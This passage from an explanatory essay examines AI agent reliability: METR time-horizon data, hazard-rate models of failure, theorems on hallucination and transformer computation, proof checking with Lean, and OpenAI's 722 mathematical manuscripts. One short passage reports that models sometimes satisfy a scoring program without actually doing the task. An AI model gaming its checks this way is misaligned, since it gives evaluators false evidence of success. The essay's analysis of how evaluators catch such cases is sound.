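Someone who needs the model to succeed four times in five can therefore give it only much shorter tasks than the headline figure implies. But the same gap counts against the error argument, because success on long tasks is far higher than compounding the failure rate on short tasks would predict. If Opus 4.5 had a constant chance of failure per minute of task length, and that chance produced 80% success at 27 minutes, it would complete only 9% of tasks that take a person 4 hours 49 minutes, but it completes half of them.

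OpenAI's internal results provide another test, because they cover two neighbouring ranges of task length. In October, its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks. With a constant hazard, they would have completed the square of that, or 21%, of tasks twice as long, but they completed 35%. In March, they completed 23% of the shorter tasks, so a constant hazard predicts 5% for the longer ones, and they completed 13%. These tasks come from OpenAI's own work, so a slower decline than a constant hazard predicts isn't peculiar to METR's test suite.

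### Risk within a task or differences between tasks

By 2026 Ord had changed his mind. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes his new conclusion that "AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate / half-life". Ord now thinks that the risk of failure declines as a task goes on. He drew on curves that Hamilton had fitted to METR's data, in which

P(success) = exp(−(t/s)^κ).

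The parameter s sets the time scale. A κ of 1 means a constant hazard, and a lower κ means success falls more slowly as tasks get longer. Hamilton found κ values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and 0.37 for people. Ord had noticed in 2025 that people did better on long tasks than they would under a constant hazard, and suggested that they might be better at correcting failed subtasks.

Zhao shows that the curve can't establish how the risk changes within a task. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour for a particular model, and the other half have a half-life of 16 hours. Within every task the hazard is constant, yet the average declines slowly:

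| Task length | Harder tasks | Easier tasks | Average | Constant hazard matching the one-hour average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 96% | 73% | 73% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 84% | 45% | 28% |
| 16 hours | Practically 0 | 50% | 25% | 0.6% |

Nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier kind, so on average the model seems to become more reliable as it works. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

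Running the same tasks several times helps distinguish the two explanations. If the hazard is constant, a model succeeds in both of two runs of a two-hour task as often as in one run of a four-hour task of the same kind, because both involve four hours of risk. The curve for two successes should therefore match the curve for one success with every length halved. The lengths should shrink by more than half if the hazard falls during a task, and by less than half if it rises.

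In METR's data, requiring higher reliability usually shortens the horizon by less than a constant hazard implies. Another analysis that Zhao cites found that the horizon for succeeding in four runs out of four was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon, while a constant hazard would make it four times shorter. For five frontier models in METR's original data, Zhao's results contradict the hypothesis that the hazard is constant or falling on average. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

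The calculation does not establish that models become more error-prone as they work. It assumes that a four-hour task is like two similar two-hour tasks in a row, which nobody has tested with METR's tasks. Zhao warns that the same result could appear if the time a task takes humans is only a loose measure of its difficulty. To settle the question, researchers would have to give models the same task at several lengths.

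METR's repeated runs show that much of the failure isn't random. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR now normally runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every task, all six results would agree on only 3% of tasks, instead of about two thirds.

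If failures came from small errors made at a steady rate, they would be spread over nearly all tasks of a given length. GPT-5's results look more like those of a system that can do some tasks and can't do others. The success rate of OpenAI's agents also varied widely with the kind of work. Working on their own, they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Small errors made at a steady rate are the wrong explanation for tasks at which a model always fails.

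This also changes the meaning of the 80% horizon. Opus 4.5 has an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, but it may be almost certain to succeed at most tasks of that length and almost certain to fail at a few, rather than having a 20% risk of failure on each one. Zhao reports that when Moss allowed tasks of equal length to differ in difficulty, the 80% horizon changed by about a factor of ten.

### Weaknesses of the horizon data

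Estimates of the longest time horizons are based on few tasks. In the enlarged test suite that METR (2026) introduced in January, 31 of 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of those and the rest have estimated times. METR's first interval for Opus 4.5's horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, and the one for Opus 4.6 from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee reports. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

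The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which has not been tested.

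Equal steps in human time may not be equal steps in difficulty for a model either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking a person 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI systems than tasks taking 30 minutes. Above that range, difficulty rises steadily with human time. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases cover the same distance on METR's chart.

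These data are too limited to measure very high reliability. Extending METR's type of curve through the two horizons for Opus 4.5 gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, while assuming a constant hazard gives about four minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks and because a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The error argument is mostly about this level of reliability, so METR's horizons can't settle it.

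Scores also depend on what counts as success. Models sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing the task. METR uses other models and keyword searches to find such cases, and human reviewers then decide which results to change. The group of longest tasks has only 31 tasks, so rejecting a model's successes on three of them would lower its success rate on that group by about ten percentage points.

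Witkin makes a more basic objection in *Against the METR graph*, that the tasks are too artificial and the sample of people too small and biased for us to learn much about real work. A program can score every task in the original suite, few of the tasks penalize mistakes, and none involves working with other agents. METR itself acknowledged most of these differences from real work. They probably make recovery easier, because an agent that can run a test and see it fail has a good chance of correcting its error.

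OpenAI's records suggest a large gap between how agents perform on tidy tests and on research work. In October, its agents completed fewer than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Several months earlier, Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours on METR's tests. The comparison involves different models and kinds of work, but it supports Naam's view that horizons on tidy tasks exaggerate what agents can do alone.

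METR tried to address some of these problems in November 2026, in the update by Kinniment and colleagues. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that they added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but models did worse where success required judgment. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These failures show that a long horizon on tasks a program can check doesn't carry over to work that depends on judgment. They are not evidence that small errors compound, because a test design can be useless if the idea behind it is poor, even when the model carries out every step correctly.

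## What mathematics proves about errors and reasoning

Experiments can show how far present models get, but they can't rule out a limit that appears only in longer or harder tasks. Several theorems seem to establish such limits. Some concern facts that a model could not have worked out from its training text, others what any computer program can do, and others how much a model can compute before it starts to answer. How much these limits matter for reliable reasoning depends on whether the model may admit ignorance, write out its steps or have its work checked.

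### Facts that appear only once

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model produces. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala proved that a base model that predicts text well must hallucinate at a certain rate, even if its training text contains no falsehoods. Their theorem covers arbitrary facts, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday. Nobody can derive such a fact from other facts, so a model that has not seen it must guess.

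The proof uses Alan Turing's method for estimating how much is missing from a sample. If 20% of the birds in a sample belong to species that appear only once, about 20% of future sightings will be of species not in the sample. Similarly, if 20% of the factual statements in the training text report a fact found nowhere else in it, about 20% of such statements in new text will report facts absent from the training text.

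A calibrated model is one whose probabilities match the frequencies in real text, so it gives unseen facts about 20% of its probability. But it can't tell which unseen statements are true. It has to spread that 20% over true and false ones alike, and there are far more false ones. When the model writes freely, nearly 20% of its statements of this kind will therefore be false. With 99% probability over the choice of training text,

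hallucination rate ≥ m − miscalibration − 300 × F/H − 7/√n.

Here m is the share of statements whose fact appears only once, F/H is the ratio of true to false statements of that kind, and n is the number of training documents. For birthdays there are 364 false dates for each true one, so the third term is 0.82 and the formula guarantees nothing. It is useful only where false statements outnumber true ones by much more, as they do for lunches.

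Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved a version that works for birthdays and allows for questions and for the answer "I don't know":

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is again the share that appears only once, E is the number of possible wrong answers, N is the number of training examples and δ measures miscalibration. Take a billion examples, 20% of them about people whose birthday appears only once. For a perfectly calibrated model the bound is

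0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.0050 ≈ 0.189,

so the model gets at least 18.9% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20%, so there is little room to strengthen the bound.

More training text may not help much, because in many large collections a roughly constant share of items appears exactly once, however much the collection grows. Training on the same text again doesn't help either, because it adds no independent mention of any fact.

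The bound does not concern logic, however. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate facts that appear many times in its training text, or systematic facts such as 572 < 120,523, which follow from a rule the model can learn.

### Telling valid statements from invalid ones

Models do make mistakes about systematic facts, and the 2025 paper connects these to a simpler task, in which a program must sort valid statements taken from real text from an equal number of random invalid ones. Any language model can do this by accepting every statement to which it assigns a probability above a threshold. If there are a million plausible invalid statements, the threshold is one in a million.

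Suppose the model wrongly accepts 300,000 of them. Each has a probability above one in a million, so the model will write an invalid statement more than 30% of the time. In the sorting test, these mistakes affect 30% of the invalid half, or 15% of the whole. Wrongly rejected valid statements have a similar effect, because a calibrated model must then give more probability to unlikely statements, and most of those are invalid. Together these give

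error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − V/E − δ,

where V/E is the ratio of valid to invalid statements.

A model may be bad at telling correct sentences from incorrect ones because its design is too weak for the task. The language models of the 1980s predicted each word from only the previous two. They had to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" in the same way, so when choosing between "her mind" and "his mind" for this pair, they were wrong at least half the time.

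A better model removes this kind of error. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. Spelling it out helped because the model receives the word as tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE", not as letters.

The proof applies to any system fitted to the overall distribution of text, whether or not it writes one token at a time, so it doesn't support LeCun's claim that autoregressive generation causes the errors.

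### Why a model that may abstain escapes the bound

A program that answers every question with "I don't know" never hallucinates. A more useful program could combine a database of checked answers with a calculator and decline all other questions. The theorems allow such programs because the bound subtracts δ, the model's miscalibration. In the birthday example, an error-free model is possible if δ is at least 0.189.

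If δ is above zero, rescaling the model's probabilities would lower its loss, so pretraining pushes δ towards zero. People who write about a birthday usually state the date, and a model trained to imitate them will state one too. Post-training has different goals and can raise δ. GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The bound therefore applies to base models, while a finished chatbot can avoid these errors by declining to answer.

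A model still has to recognise when it is likely to be wrong. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work in which models' internal activity helped predict whether their answers were correct, so models have some of the information they need. They argue that developers train models to ignore it because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way, and the tenth gave only partial credit for admitting uncertainty.

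Suppose two models each know the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions. One declines the other 400, while the other guesses and gets 10% of them right:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Score of the model that declines | Score of the model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 640 |
| 1 point | 600 | 280 |
| 9 points | 600 | −2,600 |

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

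p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs nine points.

This shows why guessing raises scores on most tests, but not how much of the hallucination in finished models comes from such tests. Three of the paper's four writers work at OpenAI, which has some interest in attributing hallucination to the benchmarks. The arithmetic holds regardless. It also makes published hallucination rates hard to interpret, because a model can lower its rate by knowing more or by declining to answer more often. A rate therefore means little without the share of questions the model answered. The best model in the 2026 test on Colombian law got 90.5% right, but that figure doesn't show whether the remaining 9.5% were confident falsehoods or refusals.

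Tests designed to measure hallucination "have struggled to gain traction within the AI community," according to the 2025 AI Index, an annual survey of the field quoted by Kalai and colleagues. They also give two small examples of their own. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday, although they had told it to answer only if it knew. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama all failed to give the right title and year for his dissertation. These examples date from May 2025, and none of the three models searched the web for the dissertation, so they illustrate the problem but don't measure how common it is in late 2026.

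### A truth built to contradict every model

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) counts any departure from the correct answer as a hallucination. It proves that for any language model, there is some choice of correct answers under which the model hallucinates on infinitely many questions. The proof uses diagonalisation, the method Georg Cantor used in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

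List all the models and all the questions, and write down every answer. Then define the truth so that it disagrees with the first model on the first question, with the second model on the second question, and so on down the diagonal. With whole numbers as answers, the start of the table might look like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Model B | 4 | 2 | 9 |
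| Model C | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Truth, one more than the diagonal answer | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Truth, one more than the largest answer on or above the diagonal | 5 | 8 | 10 |

The first version of the truth makes each model wrong at least once. The second makes Model A wrong on every question, Model B from the second question on, and Model C from the third on, so every model in the list gives infinitely many wrong answers. A program can compute this truth, since it only has to run the models and add one.

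The proof relies only on language models being computer programs, so it applies equally to a pocket calculator, a conventional theorem prover or the system that LeCun wants to build instead. It also applies to people if a computer could simulate a human brain. It therefore can't show that next-token prediction is worse at reasoning than any other method.

Xu and colleagues' proof doesn't show that models must fail at any particular useful subject, because the truth in it is constructed only to contradict the models' answers. For example, a short program can add any two whole numbers correctly, given enough memory. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't explain hallucinations on problems within a model's computational abilities. They also note that a model may decline any number of questions, and that the theorem doesn't apply to a model that gets information about the truth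 from outside its training examples, such as from a database.

Some natural problems cannot be solved by any program. The best known is the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will ever stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly in every case. A model that always answers yes or no must therefore be wrong infinitely often. If it were wrong on only 50 questions, for example, a programmer could store those 50 correct answers in a table, use the model for the rest and have a complete solution. But a system that may decline to answer doesn't have to be wrong. It could run the given program for a day, answer "yes" if it stopped and otherwise say "I don't know".

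### Unavoidable errors can be rare

A model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still give users a wrong answer extremely rarely. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that answers only the first 20 correctly is wrong on all the rest, but users will see a mistake only about once in a million questions.

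Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) proved in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that, for any set of correct answers, including one built by diagonalisation, there is a training method that makes the probability of hallucination as small as desired, given enough correct training examples drawn from the questions that users ask. Their proof uses a program that memorises its training examples. This works because very long questions are rare, and with enough data nearly every shorter question that users might ask will have appeared in training.

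The method needs an impractically large amount of data. With 26 letters and a space, there are more than 10²⁸ possible strings of up to 20 characters, while the whole indexed web has about 5 × 10¹⁴ tokens. Suzuki and colleagues don't recommend the method, and they show that no other method could do much better without assumptions about language. Real models need much less data because language and mathematics have patterns. The theorem is still a good answer to the claim that hallucination is inevitable, because it holds under the same conditions. If a model often hallucinates in practice, the cause must be its data, its training or the difficulty of the computation, not diagonalisation.

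*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) presents diagonalisation as one of the limits on scaling, along with the halting problem, the limited capacity of finite models and the difficulty of learning rare facts. It concludes that failures "scale with capability". The theorems do not support that conclusion, because none of them compares a weaker model with a stronger one or gives a size at which improvement stops.

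The paper's proof that every model fails infinitely often is also flawed. It makes the truth for question k contradict model number k mod (k + 1), the remainder when k is divided by k + 1. That remainder is always k, so the construction guarantees only one failure for each entry in its list of models. The claim is still correct, and Xu and colleagues prove it.

According to another theorem, learning m unrelated yes-or-no facts takes a number of examples at least proportional to (m/ε²) × ln(m/δ), where ε is the permitted error rate and δ here is the permitted chance of failure. This bound seems far too high if the examples are correct and cover the facts evenly. For 1,000 facts, about 9,900 random examples give a 95% chance of seeing every fact at least once, and a program that has memorised every fact makes no mistakes. With an ε of 1%, the formula multiplies that number of examples by 10,000.

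Mohsin and colleagues are right that a finite model can't store unlimited arbitrary facts, and their survey covers real weaknesses in how models handle long contexts and retrieval. They also propose ways to reduce several of these problems, including having models look up facts and changing how they learn to use long contexts.

### What a model can compute before it answers

The transformer, the design behind nearly all of these models, has a specific weakness that can be proved mathematically. It passes its input through a fixed number of layers, which can each process all the tokens in parallel but must run one after another. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, provided that the precision of its arithmetic grows no faster than the logarithm of the input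 length. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to much higher precision.

TC⁰ contains the problems that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve, however long the input. The circuit may use many simple components, each of which computes AND, OR, NOT or a majority vote. Merrill and Sabharwal see a trade-off in the transformer's parallelism, which makes it well suited to large-scale training but limits what it can compute in a fixed number of layers.

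Tracking five shuffled cups seems to lie outside this class. The input is a list of shuffles, each applied to the result of the one before, and the model has to give the final order. Most researchers believe that no circuit with a fixed number of layers can do this for lists of every length, but nobody has proved it. If they are wrong, this limit does not hold.

The limit applies as the list grows without end, so it implies little about short lists. Combining neighbouring shuffles in pairs halves their number each round, so ten rounds reduce 1,000 shuffles to one. A model with dozens of layers might in principle carry out those rounds, though it would have to learn how. Other problems have no known shortcut of this kind.

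A chain of thought removes the barrier. The model writes the order of the cups after the first shuffle, reads it back, applies the second shuffle and continues. Each step is easy, and the text holds the result until the next one. How much this adds depends on the number of steps:

| Steps before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to the logarithm of the input length | Little more than TC⁰ |
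| Proportional to the input length | Everything that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, including the cups |
| Up to a polynomial in the input length | Exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Everything that any computer can solve |

The second and third rows come from Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises the result in the fourth row, and *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) summarises the result in the last row. A related paper, *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), proves that a polynomial number of steps is enough to imitate any polynomial-size circuit.

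Older experiments are consistent with this. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021 that solved 20.6% of a set of school mathematics problems, but 5.2% when its developers trained it to answer without intermediate steps. Codex, an early OpenAI programming model, became two to three times less likely to succeed with each operation that researchers added to a chain.

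Writing out the steps makes the answer longer. If each arrangement of the cups takes five tokens, 1,000 shuffles take 5,000 tokens, and the model can make a mistake on any of them. The theorems show only that suitable parameters exist, and Merrill and Sabharwal warn that training might not find them, as happened in Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-finding task. Still, the TC⁰ result doesn't rule out logical reasoning by a model that writes out its steps.

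### A fallible author with a reliable checker

A model can produce reliable proofs without being right every time if a sound verifier, meaning one that accepts only correct outputs, checks its work. Every proof the verifier accepts is valid, even if the model fails 999 times out of 1,000. Errors increase the number of attempts, and so the computation, needed to find a valid proof.

Soundness matters a great deal when the author is poor. Suppose 1% of a model's proofs are correct and the checker accepts all of those:

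| Share of wrong proofs that the checker accepts | Share of accepted proofs that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 1% |
| None | None |

A checker that catches 99% of wrong proofs sounds good, but half of what it accepts is wrong.

Working one step at a time also reduces the computation needed, as in the million-move Tower of Hanoi run. If a model gets each step of a 200-step proof right 90% of the time, it would need about 1.4 billion attempts on average to write the whole proof correctly in one go. If a program checks every step and the model retries only the failures, it needs about 222 single-step attempts. This assumes that someone has divided the proof into steps that a program can check, and that retries are independent.

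Mathematicians can check proofs with Lean, a programming language for formal proofs. The writer states every definition and inference in code, and Lean checks that each inference follows from the rules. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues recommend Lean in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* because language models' unreliability otherwise limits their use in research.

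The impossibility theorems still apply to the combined system. No program can decide every question of logical consequence, so for some statements the search will run forever without finding a proof or a refutation. In those cases the system gives no answer, rather than a wrong one.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's mathematical results show how this works in practice and how much checking is still needed. In August 2026 the company published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. An internal version of its Astra model found the arguments, people used the model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then wrote a Lean proof of each. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped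 researchers*, an unreleased model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and formalising and verifying it took another 17.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and that the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. Dividing families by problems gives about 9%, but this isn't a success rate, because OpenAI chose which results to publish and one family can contain several results.

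About 42% of OpenAI's main results had a formal Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). A company representative said OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, which cites Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn research. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

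On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. The proof checker Lean would have rejected a proof that depended on a wrong sign. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to correct proofs, assumptions, statements and citations. Within a day of publication, it had withdrawn or revised 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%. It found these problems in its own audit, and outside experts had hardly begun checking, so the true share of manuscripts with errors is probably higher. However, not all 17 contained a false theorem, and some of the revisions may have been minor.

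The best-known claims still lacked independent confirmation in the first reports. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about how hard it is to find approximate solutions, along with a restriction on where the Riemann zeta function can be zero. The independent mathematicians OpenAI consulted about the release had not endorsed the findings. The zeta result and a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture did not follow the procedure that produced most of the manuscripts, and a person had edited the zeta paper to make it readable.

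Human review is slow partly because the papers are hard to read. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) relays an article by Melissa Lee, whose senior colleague said he would have rejected one of the manuscripts outright as a journal referee. Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about another prominent result, and its answer described the result as a serious hallucination. This is weak evidence, because a language model used as a judge can be wrong too. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which presented OpenAI's attempts at ten research problems in February, had already noted that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

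A Lean proof confirms that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but people must check that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper. It also doesn't show whether the result is new. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results from August used recent ideas without properly citing them, although all ten results had Lean proofs.

### Where no sound checker exists

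Most questions people ask a chatbot have no equivalent of Lean. A program can confirm that a birthday matches a database entry, but the entry itself may be wrong. Test suites check only the cases someone thought to include, so code can pass them all and still be wrong. Proving that a program always does what its users need requires a formal specification, which somebody has to write correctly.

Partial checks still remove many errors. Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting court cases that a language model had invented. Looking up each case would have exposed the invented ones, though deciding whether a real case supports an argument takes legal judgment. When a model summarises a document, a reader or another program can compare each claim with the source, so there is no statistical reason why falsehoods about the source must survive.

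It is even harder to check judgments about whether an experiment is worth running, a diagnosis fits a patient or a philosophical argument is convincing. Experts disagree about them, and the right answer may not be known for years. A developer can use other models or human reviewers as judges, but both make mistakes, and the table of false acceptances shows how quickly those mistakes matter when good answers are rare. A model that works in these fields has to be accurate itself and recognise when to decline.
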